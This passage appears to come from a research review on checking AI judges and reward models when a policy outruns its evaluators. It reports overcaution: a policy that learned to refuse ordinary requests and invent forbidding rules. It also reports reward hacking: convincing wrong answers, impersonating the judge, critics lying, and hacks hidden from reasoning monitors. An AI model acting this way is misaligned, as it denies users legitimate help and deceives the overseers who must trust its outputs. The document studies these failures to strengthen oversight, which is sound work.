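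Such records grow slowly when outcomes arrive late. Schultzberg's example assumes 200 past changes, but a developer who finishes one policy every 3 months adds only four a year.

### Ratings before and after the consequences

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, measured how much experts' opinions of an idea change once someone has tried it. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea for a project on language models. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on their projects and wrote short papers about them. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews. Other experts had rated the same ideas before anyone tried them, on the same 1-to-10 scale.

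| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures before anyone tried them, and lower on all four afterwards. Their ratings fell significantly more on every measure, which shows that the early ratings favoured the AI ideas too much. The final difference between the two groups was not significant when each idea counted once, so the experiment doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

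The initial reviewers often assumed that a method would work, while later reviewers could see the results and the weaknesses of the experiments. The initial effectiveness ratings were almost exactly right on average for human ideas but 1.9 points too high for AI ideas. A developer who had checked the experts' ratings against results for human ideas alone would have found nothing to correct. Schultzberg shows that when the error differs between the two things being compared, as it does here, it can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. Collecting more ratings makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this error.

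Si and colleagues studied ideas for prompting techniques from a model that is now old, so the gap may be a different size for current systems. The later ratings were better informed, but they were still expert opinions. Even this partial look at the consequences took about 4,400 hours of work.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to give evaluators hindsight without waiting for real outcomes. Their policy was a shopping assistant. In ordinary RLHF, an evaluator rates the conversation as soon as it ends. In their method, a language model first simulates what the customer would do and what would follow, such as buying a television and finding that it lacks the required resolution. The evaluator then rates the conversation after seeing that simulated outcome.

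They defined true utility as 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product did not meet the customer's requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. In training with immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero, because the policy learned to claim features that products did not have. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction and true utility both rose.

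Liang and colleagues then tested two policies on 200 people, one trained on immediate feedback and the other with hindsight. Immediate ratings were too close to favor either policy, at 3.74 out of 5 for the first and 3.69 for the second. After participants learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the first policy's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. True utility was −0.16 for the first policy and 0.43 for the second, and 64% of the first policy's customers regretted their decision, compared with 23% of the second's.

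The method works because the policy can influence what a customer expects but not what the simulator reports. However, the simulator in these experiments could look up the true features of every product. For advice on a merger or a new drug, it would have to predict consequences that nobody yet knows, and its prediction would be another surrogate that needs validation.

Bansal and colleagues also used a simulator, in which 90 days pass quickly. They rewarded a policy when its final profit beat that of an earlier run from the same starting point. On a business it had not seen in training, quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 3 in 12 to 1 in 12. Average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the rise could be due to chance.

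### Judges trained on delayed results

A developer can train a model on outcomes that have already happened instead of simulating the future. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Future-as-Label* with 5,120 questions about events in politics, economics and business. For each question, a 32-billion-parameter model received only news published before a certain date and gave the probability that an event would occur. Its reward was the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual outcome.

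The model was tested on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the result. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The model's score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, while a model about seven times its size scored 0.211. A forecaster like this could judge plans by estimating each one's chance of success.

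Turtel and colleagues did not have to wait, because they chose events that had already resolved, but only after the model's training data ended. The events took days or weeks to resolve, so many were available. A clean test of two-year forecasts would need a model whose training data ended at least two years ago, so there would still be a lag. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes the slower alternative, a live training environment that poses questions about future events and assigns rewards once they resolve.

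Other researchers have trained judges on citations, which show years later how much a scientific paper influenced others. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected citation counts in March 2026 for computer science papers from 2010 to 2024, so even the newest had been out for more than a year. Their judge reads a research goal and an idea and predicts which of five citation levels the paper reached. It was right 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for random guessing.

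Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained judges on 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period to pick the one with more citations. On pairs published in 2025, after the training period, the best judge was right 83.1% of the time, up from 71.7% before training. This is evidence that a judge can learn from results that arrive late and apply what it learned to later work.

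Both groups then used a citation-trained judge to train a policy that proposes research ideas. In the experiments by Tong and colleagues, three other language models chose the trained policy's ideas over the original policy's 81.5% of the time. When a judge without citation training supplied the reward, the figure was still 73.0%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the citation data. Nobody yet knows whether other scientists will take up the new ideas. The judges' track record comes from published papers reporting completed research, but the policy's ideas are untested proposals, which the experts in Si and colleagues' experiment misjudged.

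In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) tested an ordinary AI judge against later research. Two systems based on the same model each proposed 100 ideas, one after searching papers published before June 2023 and the other without searching. Jiang compared the ideas with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. An idea's score depended on the citations and publication venue of the most successful paper that closely resembled it. The system with search scored 2.5 times as high as the other, but the judge rated the two almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the search system's ideas, those the judge considered more novel tended to match less successful papers or none, with a correlation of −0.29.

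Resemblance to later papers is a questionable criterion, because it penalises original ideas that nobody pursued. The system with search also started from real papers, which could make its ideas look more like published work. Its advantage ranged from 1.1 to 3.8 times, depending on how close a match Jiang required. The underlying model was trained on data up to December 2023, so it may have seen some of the later papers, though this applies to both systems.

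### What late results can still do

Late results can't change the training of the policy that produced them, and a developer may or may not be able to repair the damage by then. But they can be used to test a new judge without delay. A developer who has kept old outputs can have the judge score them and compare its scores with results that are already in. The comparison of mammography software did this without a new trial. Old records can therefore help a developer choose among new judges, especially since Singh and colleagues found that their judges' ranking hardly changed when the answers came from stronger models. The developer has to make sure the judges did not learn the results in training, which becomes harder as their training data become more recent.

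Late results can also expose a type of error that a developer can then look for immediately. In six of the 24 AI-written projects in Si and colleagues' experiment, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, usually to save time and money. For at least one idea, the proposed human evaluation had been a major reason for its high initial ratings. A developer who knows this can tell a judge to give no credit for experiments that are unlikely to happen, and can apply this correction to the newest policy without waiting for its results. Removing the six projects did not close the gap, so this was only one error among several. An error that only the newest policy makes will not appear in the old results.

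Completed records also show how much to trust a surrogate. Suppose that, for each of the last ten policies with full results, the success rate of its plans was at most 3 percentage points below what the judge's scores had predicted. A predicted gain of 10 points for the next policy would then be well above the largest past shortfall, while a predicted gain of 2 points would be below it. In the drug example, the predicted gain was 6 points and the shortfall was 10.

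These records are reliable only if the developer follows up a random sample of decisions. Schultzberg points out that a team that launches some changes on the judge's scores alone will measure real outcomes only for the changes it still A/B tests. The scores could stop predicting outcomes for the untested changes without affecting the results of the remaining tests.

Intermediate results can shorten the gap. If a developer trains a new policy every 3 months, 24-month outcomes lag eight generations behind, but 6-month outcomes lag only two. The developer can use the oldest policies to learn how well 6-month results predict 24-month ones, then apply that relation to newer policies, much as Netflix could use day-14 results to predict day-63 results. Policies trained in the last six months would still have only the judge's scores.

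## What happens to the evidence when the policy learns to exploit the judge?

Training a policy on a judge's scores makes outputs that the judge overrates more common, so the policy's mistakes are increasingly the ones that the judge accepts. Replacing one policy with another may also introduce mistakes that the judge misses, but only by chance. The judge's track record from before training on its scores covers outputs that the policy will soon stop producing.

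An invented example shows how this can undo good results. Half of a policy's answers are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of those. One answer in 1,000 contains a rare mistake that the judge always accepts. The rest contain ordinary mistakes, and the judge accepts 20% of them. In each round of training, the developer keeps the accepted answers and retrains the policy to produce each kind of answer in the same proportion as in the accepted set.

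| Rounds of training | Correct answers | Answers with the rare mistake | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 55% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 90.1% |
| 30 | 95.5% | 4.5% | 90.5% |
| 60 | 47% | 53% | 95% |
| 100 | 1% | 99% | 99.9% |

A developer who measured accuracy at round 30 would see that it had nearly doubled and conclude that the judge worked. Further training with the same judge then ruins the policy, even as the acceptance rate keeps rising. A sample of 1,000 answers from before training would give almost no warning, because it would contain only about one rare mistake.

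The rare mistake comes to dominate the policy's answers because the judge accepts it slightly more often than it accepts correct answers. If the judge accepted both 90% of the time, the mistake would level off at 0.2% of answers. The developer can't tell from an average error rate which case applies.

### Rising scores and falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in a simulation. A large reward model supplied the true scores, and smaller reward models trained on its labels served as judges. As optimisation pressure increased, the judge's score kept rising, but the true score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n, the true score followed a simple curve:

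true gain = d × (α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from their starting values. α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how quickly the judge's errors reduce that improvement. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and disappears at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain peaks at about best-of-150 and would disappear at about best-of-24 million. For reinforcement learning, the curve has log d in place of the second d.

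α and β changed smoothly with the size of the reward model or stayed the same when policy size and the amount of training data were held constant. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the peak true score for reward models of different sizes. But they needed true scores to fit the curve, and a developer can't get those if nobody can evaluate its policy.

Training a reward model on more human comparisons raises the peak true gain only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and let the reward model choose among up to 8,192 responses. The peak true gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that formula, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about four fifths as much gain as going from 600 to 6,000, but requires 50 times as many new comparisons. A formula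 using the logarithm without the square root fitted almost equally well.

### A check that the judge never sees

In some experiments the judge's score rises without even an early improvement in quality. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on grade-school mathematics problems, using one model to both write and judge the answers. The judge saw the problem and a proposed answer, but no reference solution. The model trained with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers, while a hidden check compared its final answers with known solutions. The policy had to answer in a short format that suppressed its reasoning. This kept its accuracy low on problems it could otherwise mostly solve, so there were many wrong answers that training could make more convincing.

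For the 4-billion-parameter policy, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8% on 1,319 test problems, averaged over three runs. Accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. When Zhou rewarded correct final answers instead of the judge's approval, the acceptance rate hardly changed relative to accuracy, which rose by 3 percentage points. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval rather than from DPO itself.

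Before training, the judge was already lenient, accepting 65% of wrong answers and 96% of correct ones. By the best-of-2 formula, that 31-point difference would give a recovery of 31%, so the judge could have passed a modest downstream test. In one run, training reduced the difference to 6 points. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were tidy and shorter on average than before, and they contained arithmetic errors rather than simple tricks of presentation.

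A second judge may not catch the exploitation. When Zhou gave the same answers to judges that had played no part in training, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama model, from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model and from 57% to 77% for a larger Qwen model. A panel that accepted an answer only if models from all three families did so still accepted 55% of wrong answers in the mildest run and 65% on average. When the panel's verdict became the training reward, its false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%. The rate for the larger Qwen model, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

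Zhou explains this by assuming that every such judge responds to how plausible an answer looks. If each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer that looks more plausible, so is any panel in which an extra vote in favour never causes a rejection. Adding judges of the same kind can make the panel stricter, but training can still make wrong answers look more plausible until every judge accepts them.

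Exploitation occurred in only some runs. With a Gemma policy, the judge's acceptance rate rose sharply in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. A developer who validated a training recipe with a single run could have seen either outcome.

### How large the gap can become

The difference between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy has a strict limit. Let a be the policy's accuracy, t the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f its false-positive rate. Then:

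- acceptance rate = a × t + (1 − a) × f
- gap = acceptance rate − a = (1 − a) × f − a × (1 − t)

The last term can't be negative, and f can't exceed 1, so the gap can be no larger than 1 − a. Put simply, the judge can overstate accuracy only by accepting wrong answers, and the policy has only so many of those. Zhou compared this limit with the gap after training in four settings:

| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Observed gap |
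|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| 8 billion parameters, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| 4 billion parameters, mathematics, reasoning allowed | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| 4 billion parameters, factual questions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

A stronger policy makes fewer mistakes on a given task, so the possible gap on that task is smaller. But developers usually move on to harder problems, where accuracy is lower and the possible gap is larger. They have little reason to train a policy on problems it nearly always solves, because nearly all its answers earn the same reward. The gap can also be small even when the judge is poor. In the mathematics setting with reasoning allowed, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training.

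Using the limit also requires knowing the policy's accuracy. An acceptance rate of 94% is compatible with an accuracy of 94% or, as in the first row, 20%. If nobody can check a superhuman policy's answers, a developer cannot use the formula to determine which figure is closer to the policy's true accuracy.

### Making the judge answer first

On these mathematics problems, Zhou reduced the judge's false-positive rate to 1.2% on the 128 test problems by making it write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. When the judge was only told to recompute the solution and reject answers when uncertain, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. The judge was the same model in both cases and could see the policy's answer throughout.

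If the judge reaches its answer independently and accepts only an exact match, it will accept a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on the problems the policy gets wrong. This judge solved 93% of the problems without help, which puts the limit at about 7%. Its false-positive rate of 71.9% is far above that, so seeing the proposed answers must have influenced the answers it recomputed.

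The remedy also blocked exploitation when used as a training reward. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. But the policy's accuracy stayed roughly the same, so blocking exploitation did not make this training recipe effective.

The limit protects a developer only when the judge can solve the task. Zhou tested this on 120 recent programming problems, using best-of-n instead of training and hidden unit tests as the criterion. A model with 1.7 billion parameters judged its own programs. As n rose from 1 to 16, the gap between its approval rate and the true pass rate grew from 20 to 59 points, while the pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%. When this judge solved each problem first, the gap at n = 16 widened to 64 points, because most of its own solutions were wrong. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, solving the problem first reduced the gap from 38 to 23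 points.

Suppose a superhuman policy correctly solves 100 problems, of which the judge can solve only 30. If the judge accepts only answers that match its own, it will reject about 70 correct answers, and training will discourage the solutions that make the policy superhuman. This rule also needs answers that a program can match exactly, which excludes essays and research plans. And if the policy and the judge learned from similar data, they may make the same mistakes more often than independent solvers would. Debate, in which a second model attacks the answer, doesn't require the judge to solve the whole problem, but Zhou did not test it.

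### A downstream test that passed wrongly

For open-ended tasks, researchers often use a stronger AI judge for the final evaluation. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* shows that this can fail badly. The researchers used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these judges reasoned before scoring, and others scored immediately. The researchers then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters on the smaller judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps, and used the reference judge to grade the policies on 1,000 new prompts.

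Before training the policies, the researchers measured how closely each smaller judge agreed with the reference judge, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. The judges had similar scores, but the policies trained with them differed considerably.

| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge | What happened to the policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
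| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell sharply |
| The same, with a rubric written by the reference judge for each prompt | 89.7 | rose, then fell sharply |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning learned by trial and error | 85.1 | never stayed high |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 85.9 | rose to a very high level |
| 8 billion parameters, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 89.3 | rose to a very high level |

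Neither larger judges without reasoning nor a penalty for moving away from the starting policy prevented the fall, though the larger judges generally delayed it and allowed a higher peak. The judges that had copied the reference judge's reasoning succeeded by the usual standard, because a separate, stronger model rated the policies trained on their scores as improved on prompts not used in training.

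The researchers then read the outputs and found that the best-scoring policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a rule that supposedly forbade them, and add text intended to persuade the grader that the refusal was excellent. It did this consistently in more than 100 examples they inspected. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to warn against such outputs, but the judge still gave them high scores.

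The policy also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different prompts. There, a different model, GPT-4.1, compares each response with one from a baseline system. The policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.6% in creative writing, while Gemini 2.5, a much more capable model, scored 85.2%. A similar policy, trained with a judge that compared responses directly, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts.

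The policy had therefore passed two downstream tests without doing its job. Both tests used OpenAI models as the final grader, so they were less independent than their different prompts and formats suggest. The small judge may also have inherited the reference judge's weaknesses by copying its reasoning, so that outputs that fooled the small judge also fooled the large one. The results for the two 4-billion-parameter judges fit this explanation, because their agreement scores were almost equal but only the one that had copied the reasoning produced policies that fooled the reference judge.

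Anyone who read a few of these responses would have noticed the problem, so even a small sample of human reviews would have been a better criterion than a second AI judge. Another clue was that the reference judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped, probably when the policies discovered the trick. A developer who had stopped checking at step 500 would have missed the jump. A more capable policy might find a deception that readers don't notice, and then neither human reviews nor a jump in the score would show whether quality had improved.

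### Judge quality or the capability gap?

If hacking depends mainly on how far the policy is ahead of the judge, every new generation of policies will make an existing judge less safe to use. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) calls this the gap account and compares it with a judge account, in which the judge's own ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones determines how badly training can fool it. Developers should want a better judge on either account, but the two differ on what happens when the policy improves and the judge stays the same.

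Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, using GRPO and eight different judges in 12 pairings. The measure of judge quality was the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The depth of hacking was the share of the available room by which the false-positive rate had risen:

depth = (false-positive rate late in training − rate at the start) ÷ (1 − rate at the start)

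With the best judge and the smaller policy, the rate went from 16% to 47%, a depth of about 0.37. With some weaker judges, the depth was close to 1. Across the 12 pairings, depth correlated at −0.69 with judge quality, so training tended to fool better judges less. Its correlation with the judge's lead over the policy was only −0.30, which could easily be due to chance.

One comparison that Wang planned in advance also contradicts the gap account. A judge with 3 billion parameters had a larger lead over the small policy than a judge with 7 billion had over the larger policy. The gap account predicts that the 3-billion-parameter judge should take at least as long to fool, but the small policy fooled it 3.5 times sooner in training, and to a depth of 0.82, compared with 0.41 for the 7-billion-parameter judge.

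However, the experiment can't separate the two accounts. Wang calculated the judge's lead from its quality and the policy's starting accuracy, so with only two policies, lead and quality largely vary together. The 95% interval for the difference between their correlations with depth runs from −0.95 to 0.00. None of the pairings resembles a superhuman policy with a much weaker judge, either. In 11 of the 12, the judge was at least as large as the policy. The one smaller judge came from a different model family and solved 58.5% of the problems, about the same as its policy's 61%.

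Other work offers a little evidence for each account. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters overoptimised by about the same amount, which favours the judge account, though they noted that other internal results disagreed. In earlier work that Wang cites, researchers trained a policy against a judge weaker than the policy and found that weakening the judge further made hacking faster, which both accounts would predict.

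A judge's size alone was a poor predictor of how well it would resist exploitation. Within each model family, the larger judge was harder to fool, but judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families reached depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. None of the 12 pairings improved accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points on average. In the worst pairing, accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the judge came to accept nearly every answer. When the policies were rewarded for correct answers instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, but the smaller one showed no clear gain.

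Accuracy measured during training could have hidden this failure. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy's randomly sampled answers became 23 percentage points more accurate in the first 50 steps. When the policy always chose its most probable next word, accuracy rose by only 3.5 points, within the margin of error. Training had mostly made the policy give its most likely answers more consistently. A developer who measured only the random samples would have concluded that the judge had taught the policy something new.

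Wang also found that exploits transferred less than in Zhou's experiments. Wrong answers that fooled a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge barely affected a Llama judge, and those that fooled larger Qwen2.5 judges worked on it only partly. A judge from another model family can therefore catch some exploitation, but its approval does not rule exploitation out.

### Predicting the first flaw that a policy exploits

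A judge may have a serious flaw that never matters because the policy never writes anything that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined the two factors in a measure called exposure:

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses with the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts

At 256 responses per step, a flaw that appears in 1% of responses and gets past the judge 75% of the time is rewarded an average of 1.92 times per step. This is the lowest exposure at which any flaw took hold in the main experiments.

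Lyu and colleagues studied 14 known kinds of answer with no real content, such as meaningless symbols or bare claims to be correct. Some judges often accepted these answers despite having the correct one for comparison. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy produced only 19 of them by itself in 174,760 responses, and nothing went wrong in three runs without intervention. So they planted such answers in the policy's earlier training data in varying amounts, measured the exposure of each kind, then trained the policy with GRPO against seven judges.

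The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first flaw to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the right flaw in only 6 of these runs, and the policy's production rate alone in 2. Six further runs had only two planted flaws, chosen so that exposure and one of its factors predicted different flaws. Exposure predicted the right flaw in all six, and also roughly when the exploitation would begin.

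A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether the policy would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate, and the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model that developers built this judge from was 93.3% accurate, but the policy exploited it in only one of three runs. The more accurate judge was also more likely to accept some of the empty answers.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. When the judge accepts a share q of the responses in a group of eight, GRPO gives each accepted response an advantage of √(7(1 − q) ÷ (8q)). The vulnerable judges initially accepted about a fifth of responses on hard problems, for an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0, and almost two thirds on easy problems, for an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8. A successful exploit on a hard problem therefore changed the policy about 2.6 times as much as one on an easy problem would have.

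Fixing one flaw gave little protection. When the researchers blocked the flaw that had taken hold in an earlier run, another took hold only 10 or 20 steps later than the first had. Exposure correctly predicted the new flaw in three of the four runs with a blocked flaw, but it predicts only the first flaw to take hold in a run. In several runs a second flaw later replaced the first, and the judge always accepted the second more often, as with the rare mistake in the invented example.

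These results mean that a judge's record provides only one of the two factors a developer needs to forecast how a stronger policy will behave. The other depends on the new policy and has to be measured from its outputs. Lyu and colleagues needed only 4,000 samples for this, about 5% of the responses in one training run. If the judge accepts a known flaw 80% of the time and the old policy never wrote it, a developer can check before training whether the new policy does.

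A sample can miss a rare flaw. One that appears once in 10,000 responses has a 67% chance of being absent from 4,000 samples. Even if the judge always accepted it, it would be rewarded only about 0.026 times per step. The flaws that took hold had been rewarded at least 234 times before they did. At that rate, 234 rewards would take about 9,000 steps, and these runs lasted 300. A much longer run might reach that number, and sooner if the early rewards made the flaw more common.

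The larger problem is flaws that nobody has listed. A developer can search for empty answers in advance because any reader can recognise one. A subtle reasoning error that no available reader can follow would not be on the list, and collecting more samples would not reveal its exposure. Stronger policies probably write fewer empty answers and more plausible mistakes, so this method is likely to cover less of the risk as policies improve.

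### When training removes the warning signs

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can search it for signs of reward hacking. This check can fail if training acts on what the reasoning contains. Google analysed one training run in which this happened.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), reports that over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of unmentioned hacks grew from about 11 to 46.

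A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. In a comparable run after Google removed access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that training on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

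A hidden check of the final answers can lose its value in a similar way even if it is never part of the reward. If a developer trains 20 versions of a policy and keeps the one that does best on the check, the developer has used the check as the judge in a best-of-20 selection and needs a different check to find out how good the chosen policy is.

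## Can expert review with AI help keep certifying the judge?

When people can no longer tell a policy's good outputs from its bad ones, help from another model might let them do so again. This could work if recognising an error is easier than finding one. A reviewer may miss the false step in a 40-page argument but see that it is false once a model points to it. The reviewer's verdicts could then serve as the criterion for validating an AI judge. The judge could also get the same help while it scores outputs for training.

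The judge in the earlier best-of-2 example accepts 90% of a strong policy's correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones, for a recovery of 10%. Suppose a second model, the critic, identifies the real error in 70% of wrong answers, and the judge recognises that error 90% of the time. The judge then rejects 63% of the wrong answers it would have accepted, and its false-positive rate falls to about 30%. If the critic's mistaken objections also make the judge reject 10% of the correct answers it would have accepted, recovery is 81% − 30%, or about 51%.

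Most of this gain disappears if the judge can't tell a real error from an invented one. If the critic objects to every answer and the judge accepts the objection 63% of the time, whether or not the answer is correct, recovery is under 4%.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test such help, called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without consulting any expert, and experts score the results at the end. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a superhuman policy, but the experimenters can still find out whether the work is right.

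Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran an early, simplified test of AI help, with answer keys in place of experts. People answered exam questions from specialised subjects, or had five minutes to answer a question about a 5,000-word story. They could chat with a language model that often made mistakes. With its help they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Each result comes from only four people and 100 questions. The researchers left out a fifth person on each task who had beaten the model without help.

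Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these data in *Confirmation bias* and found a less encouraging explanation for part of the gain. On the exam questions, people were significantly less likely to be right when they went beyond a single exchange with the model. People may often have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. If a person knows 20% of the answers and the model gets 75% of any set of questions right, this strategy scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80%, 5 points more than the model alone, without the person checking any of the model's answers. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same strategy gains 1 point.

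Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions that were hard for non-specialists, along with access to a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of them correctly. The participants knew the model was usually right. Reading its arguments for both possible answers before talking to it did not help them overall, though it did help when the model was wrong. In a second experiment, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

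Researchers still use sandwiching. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to non-experts directing a coding model and measures how close they come to what expert supervision would achieve.

The design depends on experts who are better than the policy. Errors that the experts miss don't affect the score, so a form of help that pushed a policy toward such errors would look like an improvement. Answer keys partly avoid this problem, but only for questions whose answers are already known.

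### Training with a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic can protect a judge during training. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The researchers knew the answers but kept them out of the training reward. The judge could solve 67% of the test problems itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

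In each debate, the policy first writes a solution as the proposer. The same model, with different instructions, then writes a short criticism as the critic. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the proposer, the proposer's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. Training improves both roles at once, so the critic adapts as the proposer changes.

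| Source of the training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. But the gain is only 2 points, based on four runs with a critic and three without. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty of the results because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

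The results after accuracy peaked matter more. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, the usual sign of reward hacking. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the proposer's solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Its Matthews correlation coefficient also fell steadily. This coefficient is 1 when verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 when they carry no information. With a critic, the coefficient took much longer to decline, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

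As Kenton and colleagues point out, a developer without true labels can't tell when accuracy peaks and training should stop. A method whose accuracy stays near its peak is therefore more useful than the 2-point gain suggests. But the researchers needed the hidden answers to know that accuracy held steady. On a task without them, a developer would have to assume it did.

#### The critic exploits the judge too

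In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton about the same experiments, reports that accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but may leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle error.

A developer could notice without any labels that the critic was winning nearly every debate. Choosing the right word limit is harder. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable. A developer would need the hidden answers to know that this limit was safe.

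The standard instructions were for the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it got more reward in training when the judge rejected the solution, so by late in training it rarely conceded. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this because they keep only the proposer's first answer after training, and the critic can lie as long as that answer improves. But such a critic would be a poor assistant for a human reviewer who wants to know whether a particular output is correct.

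Another experiment trained the critic with true labels. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth. The judge may have been too resistant to changing its verdict, or its votes may have been too noisy. Either way, finding errors was not the main obstacle, and the judge's ability to recognise an error when it is pointed out looks weaker than the critic's ability to find one.

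Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The proposer then exploited the judge faster. Adding a round in which the proposer answered the criticism restored accuracy almost to the level of the standard judge with a critic. Extra rounds can make up for some loss of ability in the judge. However, the critic in these debates often invented quotations, and the proposer replied with accusations in capital letters.

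### When a critic helps

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to defeat correct solutions with false objections. Kenton and colleagues think the problems were too easy for the policy, which led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by limiting the length of its reasoning.

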